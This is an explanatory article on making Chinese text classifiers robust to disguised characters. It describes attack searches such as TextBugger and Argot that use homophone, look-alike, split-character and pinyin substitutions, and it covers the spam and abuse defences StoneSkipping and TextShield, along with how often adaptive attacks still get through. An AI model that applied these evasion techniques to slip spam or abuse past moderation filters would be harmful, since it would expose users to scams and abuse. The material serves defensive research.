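# Training language models to withstand altered characters in Chinese and other non-Latin scripts

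## How written Chinese can change and still be understood

Robustness to altered characters is the ability of a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, to give the same answer when somebody has mistyped or disguised part of its input. This is especially difficult in Chinese. A Chinese reader who meets a wrong character that sounds or looks like the right one can usually work out the intended word from the context. A model often cannot, and a spam filter built on it may then let through a message that any reader would recognise as an advertisement. Researchers call a change to the written characters a perturbation if a reader can still recover the meaning. Since about 2019 they have tried two main remedies, often together, both of which rely on features of the Chinese script that alphabets lack. One adds the shape and pronunciation of characters to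 the model's input, and the other trains the model on altered text.

### Characters, sounds and words

A Chinese character nearly always stands for one syllable, and usually for one unit of meaning. Ordinary vocabulary requires about 2,000 to 3,000 characters, but Unicode, the international standard for numbering written symbols, includes more than 100,000. Each character consists of strokes, or single pen movements, which form components that recur in other characters. The character 字 ("character") has two components, 宀 above 子, with three strokes each. A character's visible shape is its glyph. Dictionaries list a character under one of its components, the radical, though many papers in this field use "radical" loosely for any component.

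More than half of commonly used Chinese characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound. In 河 (hé, "river"), the three short strokes on the left indicate water, and 可 (kě) on the right suggests the pronunciation. Characters that share a component therefore look alike and often sound alike, so a substituted character can resemble the original in both shape and sound.

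Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin pronunciation in Latin letters. A syllable has an initial, a final and a tone. For example, the pinyin of 中 ("middle") is *zhōng*, with the initial *zh*, the final *ong* and the first of four tones. People often leave out the tone marks. In *Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining* (2023), a model given pinyin without tones did better on every task than one given pinyin with tones.

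Mandarin has far fewer syllables than characters. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (Zheng and Zhou, 2026) compares about 1,300 syllables, counting tones, with the 8,105 characters of the official standard list, or roughly six characters per syllable. Whole words can also sound the same. For example, *quán lì* can be 全力 ("with full effort"), 权利 ("rights") or 权力 ("power"). These homophones make sound-alike errors easy to produce. They also rule out the crudest defence, converting everything to pinyin and ignoring the characters, though pinyin can help a model when added to the characters. Zheng and Zhou trained small models from scratch on either characters or tone-marked pinyin, then asked them to choose between a correct word and a wrong one with the same toneless pinyin. In 229 of 1,000 cases, the two words were identical in pinyin even with tones, so the pinyin gave no basis for choosing.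 On the rest, the character model was right 96.11% of the time and the pinyin models 88.85%.

Mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use traditional ones, and the two sets do not match one to one. For example, simplified 后 covers both traditional 后 ("empress") and 後 ("behind"), so a converter has to choose from the context. Written Chinese also puts no spaces between words. Most words have two or more characters, so a program that works with words must first guess where each one ends. Li, Shao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* that this leaves the boundary between character and word vague, and that a program that swaps characters without regard to words tends to produce text that no longer reads well.

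### What a model receives

A language model receives text as numbers that do not represent how characters look or sound. A tokenizer divides the text into units called tokens, which in most Chinese models of the past decade have been single characters, and gives each token an arbitrary number. The model then looks up a vector, a learned list of values, for that number. 比 ("compare") and 此 ("this") differ by a few strokes, but before training their vectors are no more alike than those of any other two characters. Wu and Yan (2026), in *CNM-BERT*, describe the characters in such models as "atomic identifiers", whose inner structure is lost when the text is tokenized. *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026) describes mainstream Chinese models today in the same way.

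Training partly offsets this. Characters that share a component often have related meanings and appear in similar sentences, which is probably why their vectors carry some information about structure. Wu and Yan measured how much by fine-tuning models (training them further for one task) to name the layout and components of single characters. A standard Chinese version of BERT, the widely used language model that Google released in 2018, scored 88.6 out of 100 on layout in the ordinary test and 71.4 on rare characters. On characters missing from its vocabulary, all of which it receives as the same "unknown" token, it scored 12.4. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model a fair amount about the shapes of common characters, but the attack results below suggest that spam filters and sentiment classifiers mostly do not use that information.

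Newer models also only approximately follow the rule of one number per character. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that allows Chinese tokens of up to five characters. Longer tokens may make altered characters more disruptive, since changing a character in the middle of one can also alter how the tokenizer divides the neighbouring characters.

English typos can also disrupt language models, but in a different way. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) showed that misspelling an important word, such as "foolish" as "folish", turns it into an unknown word for any model with a fixed word list. Most of the letters are still there, however, and a tokenizer that works with fragments of words can preserve some of them. The misspelling is also easy to locate because it is not a word, which helps a spelling corrector, a program that tries to restore the original text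 before the model reads it. A wrong Chinese character is normally a real character with its own meaning, so looking up that character alone in a dictionary will not reveal the error, and the model receives a false meaning rather than a missing or damaged word.

### Kinds of perturbation

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), who trained the RoCBert model to resist altered text, illustrate the possible changes with a sentence about the basketball player Kobe Bryant: 科比的精神值得永远学习, "Kobe's spirit is worth studying forever". Kobe's name is written 科比 (*kē bǐ*), two characters used here only for their sound.

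| Perturbation | 科比 becomes | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone substitution | 克比 | 克 (*kè*) has the same syllable as 科 (*kē*) in another tone |
| Glyph-similar substitution | 科此 | 此 looks like 比 |
| Character splitting | 禾斗匕匕 | The components of each character stand as separate characters |
| Conversion to pinyin | kebi | Latin letters without tone marks |
| Pinyin, then a look-alike symbol | keb1 | The digit 1 replaces the letter i |
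| Synonym, then homophones | 蜗壳 | A nickname, 我科 (*wǒ kē*), gives way to characters that sound like it (*wō ké*, "snail shell") |

The last two rows combine changes, which makes them harder to undo because each change hides the one before. A program with a list of characters that sound like 科 will not recover 科比 from 蜗壳 unless it also has the nickname.

Characters with nearly the same pronunciation can differ in more than tone. *Argot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a program that generates altered Chinese text, also swaps *an* with *ang*, *in* with *ing*, and *z*, *c* and *s* with *zh*, *ch* and *sh*. To find look-alikes, the program takes a character apart, adds, removes or replaces a component, and checks whether the resulting character exists. A small neural network that compares pictures of characters then picks the closest match. Argot splits only characters whose parts stand side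 by side or partly enclose one another, because readers find these less confusing when split.

Some changes that work in English work poorly in Chinese. An English word is usually still recognizable after losing a letter, but deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 ("bad") leaves 好 ("good"). Zhang and colleagues left out deletion for this reason.

People make many of these changes by accident. Most Chinese users type pinyin and choose a character from a list, and it is easy to choose the wrong one, or to type the wrong pinyin because of a regional accent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers cope so well with homophones because they see such mistakes all the time. Speech recognition software makes similar errors when it identifies the right syllable but writes the wrong character. Most accidental errors therefore involve characters that sound the same or similar.

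Someone disguising an advertisement to get it past a filter alters the words the filter depends on, may exploit the shapes of characters as well as their sounds, and can try again after a failure. A model that copes with ordinary typing errors may therefore still fail against deliberate disguise. The standard tests imitate such disguise.

### How an automatic test works

The simplest measure of a model is clean accuracy, which is how often it is right on unaltered text. To find out how far a model can be misled, researchers use a program that searches for harmful alterations. The usual search needs no access to the model's internals, because it uses only the answer and confidence score that the model returns for each text submitted.

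The search first looks for the influential words. It removes each word in turn, or replaces it with an "unknown" marker, and records how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. In symbols, the importance of word $w_i$ in text $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$I(w_i) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ without } w_i).$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is negative, but only 60% confident when the word "terrible" is removed. "Terrible" then scores 0.35, the drop in confidence. The search starts with the highest-scoring word, tries a list of replacements for it, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. It repeats this with the next word until the model's answer changes.

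This procedure is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss a successful combination. A failed search therefore does not prove that no harmful alteration exists. Trying every combination would take too much computation, because a text of 20 words with five possible replacements for each has $6^{20} - 1$ altered versions, which is more than three quadrillion.

The best-known programs differ mainly in how they rank words and where they get replacements. TextBugger finds the most important sentences, then the most important words in them, and tries inserting spaces, deleting or swapping letters, and substituting look-alike symbols or words of similar meaning. TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses only synonyms and rejects those that change the part of speech or, by an automatic measure, shift the sentence's meaning too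 far. PWWS, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), ranks words by their influence multiplied by the damage that the best available replacement would do.

In their tests on English film reviews, replacing 22% of the words with random synonyms lowered one model's accuracy from 86.55% to 45.36%. The PWWS search lowered it to 5.50% by replacing under 4% of the words. A model can therefore score far higher on randomly altered text than against a search, so the two scores are not comparable.

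Adapting these programs to Chinese mostly means giving them new lists of replacements. *RoChBert* (2022), a different system from RoCBert, keeps the search procedures of PWWS and TextBugger but supplies up to 40 sound-alike and look-alike candidates per word. Argot, which was built for Chinese, divides the text into words, ranks them by the effect of deleting each one, and tries homophones, look-alikes, splitting, synonyms and shuffled characters. Against four sentiment classifiers with about 90% accuracy on unaltered text, it succeeded on 93.73% to 99.73% of texts by changing between 9% and 14% of the characters. Homophones were the most common change.

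The attack success rate is the share of test texts for which the search finds an alteration that changes the model's answer. Most studies leave out texts that the model got wrong to begin with. In that case the accuracy that remains under attack is

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of about 87%. Some papers report accuracy after the attack and others report the success rate, so readers have to convert one to the other to compare results.

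When a model has a defence, it matters a great deal which system the search queried. Altered texts that fooled an unprotected model are a weak test of a protected one, because the defence may stop those texts but miss others that are equally harmful. In an adaptive attack, the search queries the complete system, including the defence, so it may find texts that the defence misses. If a paper tests a spelling corrector only on errors prepared in advance, the attack success rate is best read as a lower bound on what a determined person could achieve.

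### Whether readers still understand

A high attack success rate means little if the alterations have destroyed the text's meaning. Replacing every character at random would change most of a model's answers, but the model would not be at fault. Jin and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a valid alteration: people still give the text the same label, it keeps its meaning, and it still reads naturally. Character perturbations in Chinese can hardly meet the third condition in full, because readers can see the wrong character, so the first two are the ones that matter here.

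Altered text used to test English models has often failed to meet human judges' standards. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* is part of the documentation for a software library that searches for altered text that fools a model. It reports that attack success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points once researchers limited the alterations enough to satisfy human judges, which means that much of the models' apparent weakness came from bad test items.

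Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, looked at the question in Chinese. They adapted the English search procedure and tried four sources of replacements: synonyms from HowNet, a Chinese dictionary of word meanings; suggestions from a language model; homophones; and look-alikes. A fifth, composite version could use all four. Their targets were a BERT model that classified shopping reviews as positive or negative and a related model, RoBERTa, that worked on news articles. An automatic filter discarded any altered text whose similarity to the original fell below 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Four volunteers then rated 30 altered texts from each method on a scale of 1 to 5, for consistency (whether the original label still fitted) and for fluency. These are the results for the shopping reviews:

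| Replacements | Success without filter | Success with filter | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 81.20% | 56.49% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| Language model | 53.67% | 48.03% | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Homophones | 74.14% | 49.57% | 4.44 | 4.31 |
| Look-alikes | 43.21% | 31.02% | 3.75 | 3.31 |
| Composite | 96.00% | 87.50% | 3.13 | 2.94 |

Readers rated the synonyms worst, even though synonyms should by definition preserve the meaning. Liu and colleagues explain that the models already cope with common synonyms, so the search succeeds only when it picks odd ones. In one review of a parcel, "disappointing" became an idiom for utter despair, which is too strong for the context. Homophones had the best ratings for both consistency and fluency, even though the search had changed 38% of the words. On the news articles, homophones again rated highest for consistency, at 4.43, but the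 language model's suggestions were more fluent.

In one review, the search replaced 不 in 不好 ("not good") with 部 ("department"), which is pronounced exactly the same. A reader still recognizes "not good" immediately from the sound, but the classifier went from 99% confident that the review was negative to 89% confident that it was positive. In a news text, the search replaced a character in the word for "should" with a similar-sounding one that means "win", and the model changed the article's category from culture to sport based on the literal meaning of the new character.

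The ratings also cast doubt on automatic filters. Every text the volunteers saw had passed the similarity check, including the synonym versions, which had an average consistency of 2.94. The same check cut the success rate of homophones by a third. It may well have rejected alterations that readers would have accepted, since the program that measures similarity is itself a language model and presumably has the same trouble with wrong characters. This is a guess, because nobody rated the rejected texts. Homophones can also fail because some characters have several pronunciations, and a program that picks the wrong one produces a "homophone" that no reader would connect with the original.

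Four volunteers and 30 texts per method is a small sample. Argot's reader study was larger, with 25 native speakers and 50 texts. They judged the altered text readable in 84% of cases and judged that it had the same label as the original in 91%, and they rated preserved meaning at 4.6 out of 5 on average. But the volunteers saw the original beside the altered version, which makes a disguised word much easier to recognise. A stricter test, used by the later benchmark SinoGlyphBench, shows people only the altered text and asks them to restore it.

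Whether an alteration preserves meaning matters for defence as much as for testing. Adversarial training means training a model on altered examples that keep their original labels, so if an alteration has changed the meaning, the model learns a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues trained the shopping classifier this way, using successful alterations of 1,000 training reviews. With the filter on, the success rate of homophones fell from 49.57% to 35.86%, that of look-alikes from 31.02% to 15.72%, and that of the composite search from 87.50% to 60.34%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 49.32%", is the relative fall for look-alikes. The retrained model still failed on about three in five texts against the composite search. Liu and colleagues do not report its accuracy on unaltered reviews, so it is unknown whether the retraining reduced it.

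## Spam and abuse filters that use shape and sound, 2019 to 2020

Two of the earliest defences designed for disguised Chinese are StoneSkipping (2019) and TextShield (2020), which filter spam and abusive posts. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, helped build both. Each uses small neural networks, rather than a large pretrained model such as BERT, to sort short texts into harmful and normal ones. StoneSkipping gives the filter information about which characters resemble each other. TextShield also uses shape and pronunciation, but it first tries to restore the original text, and this repair accounted for most of its effectiveness.

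### StoneSkipping's similarity graph

Spammers keep inventing new character substitutions, so a filter will meet some that were not in its training data. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, wanted a filter that could handle these. They built a similarity graph, a network linking characters that look or sound alike. As far as they knew, nobody had used such a graph against Chinese spam before.

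They wrote every character in three codes and compared the codes to find the links. The table shows the codes for 课 (*kè*, "lesson") and 裸 (*luǒ*, "bare"), which share the component 果 on the right.

| Code | What it records | 课 | 裸 | Links of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin | Syllable and tone | ke4 | luo3 | 1,508,768 |
| Stroke code | One digit per pen stroke, in writing order | 4525111234 | 4523425111234 | 373,803 |
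| Zhengma | Letters that stand for components | SKF | WTKF | 5,822,480 |

The stroke codes of 课 and 裸 both end in 25111234, the eight strokes of 果. Jiang and colleagues measured the longest unbroken run of digits that two codes share, and also the longest shared sequence in the same order with gaps allowed. By the second measure the match is as close as possible, because all ten strokes of 课 occur in order within 裸. For codes in Zhengma, a system for typing characters by their components, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the total number of distinct items. The two Zhengma codes share K and F out of five distinct letters, which gives 2/5 = 0.4. The pronunciations of the two characters have little in common, but 裸 sounds close to 锣 (*luó*, "gong").

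The finished graph has 25,949 characters and 7,705,051 links. Jiang and colleagues say that a character has 297 variants on average and 2,332 at most. The average is the number of links divided by the number of characters, so it counts all the substitutions that the codes suggest, whether or not spammers have used them. Three quarters of the links come from Zhengma, whose codes are very short, so many characters probably share letters without looking much alike. The graph covers a great many possible disguises, but a reader would presumably fail to recognise a character from most of its variants.

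### From links to vectors

The next step was to turn each character's position in the graph into a vector. A program starts at a character and follows random links from neighbour to neighbour until it has a list of 80 characters. It does this ten times from every character, which yields about 260,000 lists, called random walks. Skip-gram, a standard method for learning word vectors, treats these walks as sentences and adjusts each character's vector to better predict the characters nearby. Characters that often appear on the same walks end up with similar vectors, even if no direct link joins them. This helps with compound disguises, such as a look-alike of a homophone, which may be two or more links away from the original.

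Random walks also follow the useless links. To bring out patterns that recur across the whole graph, Jiang and colleagues added 500 "variation families". A family is a probability distribution over characters, with high probabilities for characters that tend to occur on the same walks. The idea resembles topic modelling, in which a program groups the words of many documents into topics without a list of topics to start from. For each character $C$ on a walk, the program draws a family $F$ with a probability proportional to

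$$\Pr(F \mid \text{walk}) \times \Pr(C \mid F).$$

A family is therefore a likely choice if it is common on that walk and the character is common in that family. The program alternates between assigning families and training the vectors, and it now uses each character together with its family to predict the neighbouring characters and their families. The final graph vector of character $i$ is

$$G_i = \Big[\,C_i,\ \sum_j \Pr(F_j \mid C_i)\,F_j\Big],$$

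where $C_i$ is now the character's own vector, $F_j$ is the vector of family $j$, and the square brackets join the two parts end to end. The second part is an average of the family vectors, weighted by how strongly the character belongs to each family. A character with few informative links of its own can in this way borrow information from its families.

Graph vectors carry information about resemblance but almost none about meaning. For 惊 ("shock"), the three closest characters by graph vector are 景 ("view"), 晾 ("dry") and 谅 ("forgive"), all of which contain the component 京. The three closest by ordinary skip-gram vectors, which are learned from text, are characters for surprise and fright. A filter needs both kinds of information. In one example, a filter with graph vectors caught a scam message that had 江 ("river") in place of 红 ("red"), while a filter with text vectors missed it. In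 another, the filter with text vectors caught an undisguised insult that the one with graph vectors missed.

StoneSkipping combines the two vectors with a gate, a small trainable function that sets how much of each to use. If $T$ is the text vector and $G$ the graph vector, the gate computes

$$P = \sigma(W[G,T] + b), \qquad N = P \odot T + (1-P) \odot G.$$

Training sets the values of $W$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Suppose the weight in $P$ is 0.8 at one position, where the text vector has 0.5 and the graph vector has −0.5. The mixed vector $N$ then has 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.3 at that position. The weights depend on the character, so the mix can give more weight to meaning for one character and to resemblance for another.

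A two-layer network processes the message's mixed vectors in both directions to add context, and a small classifier then labels the message. In the complete system, the characters closest to 惊 include 悚 ("afraid"), which resembles it in shape and meaning.

### How well StoneSkipping worked

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on text messages, where most of the spam was false advertising and scams, and on product reviews, where most of it was abuse. About half of each collection served for training and half for testing, with roughly 49,000 messages and 37,000 reviews in each half. Altered characters occurred only in the test half, so the filter had to recognise every disguise without having seen one. These are the accuracies:

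| System | Text messages | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text vectors (skip-gram) | 80.7% | 69.3% |
| Spelling corrector (Pycorrector) | 78.2% | 68.8% |
| Best older method applied to the same graph | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| StoneSkipping, graph vectors only | 83.9% | 81.2% |
| StoneSkipping, graph and text vectors joined without a gate | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| StoneSkipping, complete | 85.1% | 85.4% |

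On text messages, most of the improvement comes from using a graph at all. Older methods of turning the same graph into vectors come within 1.3 percentage points of the complete system, and variation families and the gate add little. On reviews, the complete system leads those methods by 6.2 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest the lead is larger because reviews have richer content and more complex disguises. Much of it appears in the last row, which adds both the gate and the network that reads context, and no test separates their effects.

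Adding shape to the vectors did not reliably help without a graph. A method that learns from strokes scored 80.0% on text messages and 72.4% on reviews. Another, which learns from pictures of characters, scored 77.8% on reviews but only 50.5% on text messages, hardly better than guessing. Both methods were designed to use shape to represent meaning more accurately. For 惊, the stroke-based vectors still return characters that mean "surprised" or "shake" rather than look-alikes. A defence needs vectors trained specifically to place a character close to its likely replacements.

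Accuracy alone also doesn't show which kinds of errors remain. Jiang and colleagues also give F1 scores, which combine the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If these scores refer to the spam class, as is usual, the reported results imply that StoneSkipping caught about 73% of the spam reviews and wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones. With the spelling corrector, the filter caught only about 41% of the spam.

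The test sets mix altered and unaltered messages, and each has a single overall score, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the altered messages. No one tested the finished filter by searching for alterations that would still fool it. Every node of the graph is a single Chinese character, so the graph does not help with inserted symbols, words in Latin letters or characters split into their components.

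### TextShield: repair by translation

In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) handled these other changes by repairing the text before classifying it. They treated repair as translation from altered Chinese into ordinary Chinese. Their filters had two tasks, detecting abusive posts and detecting pornographic ones.

Like most translation models of the time, the repair model has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the altered sentence into vectors, and the decoder writes out the repaired sentence one character at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the altered sentence that matter for the next character. An extra connection helps the model copy characters unchanged, since most need no repair. For example, the model turns 远离堵搏 into 远离赌博 ("keep away from gambling"). Both wrong characters look like the correct ones and are pronounced exactly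 the same.

Training requires pairs of altered and original sentences. If $D$ is the set of pairs, $x_{\text{adv}}$ an altered sentence and $x_{\text{ori}}$ its original, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_{\text{adv}},\,x_{\text{ori}})\in D} \log p(x_{\text{ori}} \mid x_{\text{adv}}; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable values. The penalty is small when the model gives the correct original a high probability. At a probability of 0.9 a pair contributes about 0.1, and at 0.1 it contributes about 2.3.

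Li and colleagues generated 2 million pairs for each task. Half came from film comments on the website Douban, and half from the posts that they had collected for the task itself, 10,000 harmful and 10,000 normal. A program made six kinds of alteration:

- inserting a meaningless symbol into a word
- converting a word to pinyin, sometimes with a typing error in the pinyin
- splitting characters
- switching from simplified to traditional characters
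- glyph-similar substitution
- homophone substitution

A million pairs from at most 20,000 posts means an average of at least 50 altered versions per post. Li and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the test posts from these pairs. If they did not exclude them, the repair model was trained on the correct versions of some test posts, which would make the automatic tests easier than they look.

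### Three vectors per character, and two ways to fuse them

Repair leaves some alterations in place, so the classifier also receives three vectors of 128 numbers for every character, representing its meaning, shape and sound. The meaning vector comes from skip-gram trained on characters in ordinary text. The shape vector comes from a small image network, adapted from an early one for reading handwritten digits, which processes a picture of the character measuring 24 by 24 pixels. The sound vector comes from rewriting the whole text in pinyin and training skip-gram on the syllables.

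When 堵 replaces 赌, the meaning vector changes completely, but the sound vector stays the same because both characters have the pinyin *dǔ*. The shape vector should change only slightly, but this isn't guaranteed because the image network is trained together with the classifier, using only labels for whether each post is harmful, and never receives examples of which characters look alike.

Li and colleagues tried two ways of fusing the vectors. Early fusion joins them before the main network:

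$$V = [V_S \oplus V_G \oplus V_P],$$

where $S$, $G$ and $P$ stand for semantics (meaning), glyph and phonetics (sound), and $\oplus$ joins vectors end to end. One network then receives 384 numbers per character. Intermediate fusion gives each kind of vector a network of its own and joins only the results:

$$V = [F_S(V_S) \oplus F_G(V_G) \oplus F_P(V_P)].$$

Early fusion needs fewer parameters, and the network can relate a character's shape to its sound and meaning from the start. Intermediate fusion needs three networks instead of one, but one of them can follow the sequence of sounds through the text without interference from a misleading meaning vector. ChineseBERT, a pretrained model from 2021, also combines shape, sound and meaning before its main network.

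### Results on unaltered and real disguised posts

Li and colleagues tested the defences with two common classifiers. TextCNN classifies text by patterns of two to four characters, and BiLSTM processes it in both directions. The table gives the results for TextCNN on abusive posts. TextCorrector is a commercial correction service from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Real disguised posts caught: at most one alteration | Real disguised posts caught: more than three | Success of adaptive attack |
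|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.8% | 45.8% | 86.0% |
| Pycorrector | 84% | 49.1% | 49.0% | 83.0% |
| TextCorrector | 85% | 49.8% | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Three vectors, early fusion | 85% | 79.0% | 73.6% | 68.7% |
| Three vectors, intermediate fusion | 87% | 71.4% | 72.9% | 62.2% |
| Repair only | 87% | 85.7% | 83.6% | 37.5% |
| Repair and early fusion | 86% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 24.0% |
| Repair and intermediate fusion | 88% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 21.9% |

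Li and colleagues say that accuracy on unaltered text falls by under 2% with the vectors alone and under 1% with repair added. The losses in their results are small but slightly larger than that. Early fusion alone lowers TextCNN's accuracy on abuse detection by three percentage points, and repair with early fusion lowers it by two. Repair with intermediate fusion does not lower it, and lowers accuracy by at most one point in the other three combinations of task and classifier.

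The middle columns come from 2,000 abusive posts in which people had disguised at least one word. TextCNN without a defence caught fewer than half of those with at most one alteration. The three vectors with early fusion raised this to 79.0%, repair alone to 85.7%, and the two together to 92.3%. Both methods catch many of the same posts that TextCNN alone misses, but combining them still cuts the share missed from 14.3% with repair alone to 7.7%. BiLSTM showed the same pattern, starting lower, at 35.0%, and reaching 90.0% with both methods. On 2,000 disguised pornographic posts, the best system caught 94.4% of those with at most one alteration.

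All of these disguised posts were harmful, so the figures measure how many a filter catches, but not how often it marks harmless text as harmful. A filter that marked every post containing a strange character would score 100%. The tests on unaltered posts do not rule out this behavior, because Li and colleagues had removed all posts with altered words from that collection. A fairer test would have included harmless posts with typing errors or playful spellings, which are common online.

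TextShield's tests always use shape and sound together, so they do not show which matters more. In *Chinese Spam Detection Using a Hybrid BiGRU-CNN Network*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of adding pinyin to a later filter for chat messages. The filter's accuracy was 91.8% with characters alone and 94.7% with pinyin added. At the highest rate of homophone errors tested, the version with pinyin still scored 94.2%, while TextCNN fell from 91.6% to 88.0%. They note that their method cannot handle look-alike characters, which require information about shape.

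### Why ordinary spelling correctors failed

Pycorrector, a free spelling corrector that both teams tested, did little good. In the StoneSkipping tests, the filter that used it scored below one with plain text vectors. In the TextShield tests, it helped TextCNN catch only 0.3 percentage points more of the disguised abusive posts with at most one alteration, and lowered accuracy on unaltered posts by four points. TextShield's team also corrected the real disguised posts by hand and calculated an error rate, the number of changes needed to turn a post into its correct version relative to the post's length. For abusive posts this rate was 29.2% before any automatic correction. Pycorrector raised it to 31.9%, Baidu's service left it at 29.1%, and TextShield's repair model lowered it to 12.2%.

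Both teams trace Pycorrector to the method Yu and Li describe in *Chinese Spelling Error Detection and Correction Based on Language Model* (2014). Their program uses statistics from about 12 million sentences to estimate how probable each character is, given its neighbours. It flags an improbable character if that character also forms no dictionary word with its neighbours. It then takes similar characters from a list, keeps those that do form a word, and substitutes the most probable one if its score is high enough.

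The threshold is hard to set. In their trial sentences, which were about 70 characters long, Yu and Li had to flag 38 characters per sentence to catch 96% of the errors. They preferred missing errors to spoiling correct text. In the final test, their bolder version corrected about 14% of the errors and their cautious version about 8%. This caution suits student essays, where errors are few and scattered, but works badly for disguised posts, where errors cluster in the words that the filter relies on.

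The dictionary check also fails when errors are clustered. In 堵搏, correctly changing the first character to 赌 gives 赌搏, which the program would reject because the second character is still wrong and 赌搏 is not a word. The program replaces characters only one for one, so it cannot delete an inserted symbol, join 禾 and 斗 back into 科, or turn Latin letters into characters. Insertion and conversion to pinyin were the most common disguises in the real posts. Pycorrector may have differed in detail from the 2014 program, but these weaknesses fit the results.

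The loss on unaltered posts has another cause. Li and colleagues found that both general correctors had changed some abusive words as if they were spelling errors, which removed the evidence that the classifier relied on. Abusive words are probably rare in the correctors' training text, and a corrector is more likely to change rare words.

TextShield's repair model avoids most of these problems because of its training. Its output can be longer or shorter than its input, it can repair several neighbouring characters together, and its training pairs contain the harmful words in their correct form. The model doesn't need a better general knowledge of Chinese, because its training covers the alterations to expect and the words people are likely to disguise.

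General correctors do sometimes help, however. In *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation*, which introduced the defence AdvGraph, Li, Du and colleagues (2021) found that Pycorrector raised TextCNN's accuracy on 1,000 real disguised advertisements from 63.0% to 75.8%, though it barely reduced the success of an adaptive attack.

### What the real posts add

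The program that generated TextShield's training pairs also generated the alterations in its automatic tests. Good results on those tests show that the model can undo the six kinds of change it was trained on, but they don't show whether it can handle the changes people actually make. The 2,000 real posts per task are a better guide to this, since people wrote the disguises themselves.

The repair model seems to cope with real disguises, but less well than with artificial ones. On the artificial pairs for abuse, it reduced the error rate from 19.8% to 5.1%, removing about three quarters of the errors. It removed 58% of the errors on real abusive posts and 42% on real pornographic posts. Some of this gap may come from overlap between the artificial training and test pairs, and some from disguises that the generator did not imitate well.

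The six alterations were nevertheless well chosen. Native speakers sorted the disguised words in the real posts by type, and over 98% of the posts fitted one of the six. Switching to traditional characters was the rarest, probably because filters can easily convert them back to simplified ones before checking a post.

The repair model corrected more than 60% of inserted symbols, but fewer than 20% of homophones in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. A homophone is harder to spot than a stray symbol because it is a real character. Filters with both defences still caught most of these posts. Li and colleagues argue that repairing one or two alterations is often enough for the classifier to recognise the rest. The sound vector probably also helps, because it stays the same when a homophone replaces a character.

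### The adaptive attack

The real posts came from people trying to get past other filters, so they cannot show how well TextShield would hold up once spammers began testing their disguises against it. Li and colleagues simulated such testing with a version of TextBugger that used the six Chinese alterations. They first ran it against undefended classifiers, then tried 1,000 successful alterations per classifier and task on the protected ones. Only 8.8% of the alterations that had fooled TextCNN in abuse detection also fooled the version with repair and intermediate fusion.

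They then let the search query the complete system, including the repair model, on 2,000 posts that the system had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 21.9% of them, about two and a half times as often as before. For early fusion without repair, the rate rose from 35.4% to 68.7%. A test with only ready-made alterations would therefore have made the three vectors look like a fairly strong defence on their own.

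Even so, 21.9% is far below the 86.0% for the unprotected classifier. With clean accuracy at 88% for both, the accuracy that remains under attack is

$$0.88 \times (1 - 0.219) \approx 0.69 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.88 \times (1 - 0.860) \approx 0.12.$$

For the other combinations of task and classifier, the complete defence reduced the attack success rate from 84–89% to 24–34%, depending on the type of fusion. Most of the reduction came from repair. For TextCNN on abuse detection, repair alone lowered the rate to 37.5%, while the better type of fusion alone lowered it only to 62.2%. Training a model to undo expected alterations also helped in English, where a version of TextShield without pinyin reduced the success rate on film reviews from 88.0% to 26.5%.

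The search could alter at most four words in a post of about 40 characters, and the result had to pass an automatic check for similar meaning. When Li and colleagues allowed five words, the success rate against the complete defence stayed below 30%. The alterations that got through most often were pinyin with a further change, such as a stray dot inside a syllable or a capital letter at the start. The number of such changes is almost unlimited, and Li and colleagues proposed undoing them in a separate step before the repair model reads the text.

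The test's main weakness is that the search used only the six alterations the repair model had trained on. A determined spammer would try other kinds, perhaps a nickname written in homophones, like "snail shell" for Kobe Bryant. The adaptive attack therefore tests TextShield only against new combinations of familiar changes.

Commercial filters of the time were much easier to fool. The same search succeeded on 81.4% to 93.8% of texts against services from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, although the operators said their services could handle look-alikes and homophones. The comparison favours TextShield, which had been trained on posts from the same collection and on the same kinds of alteration. TextShield was being added to Alibaba's service when the paper appeared in August 2020.

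## Shape and pinyin in a pretrained model: ChineseBERT, 2021

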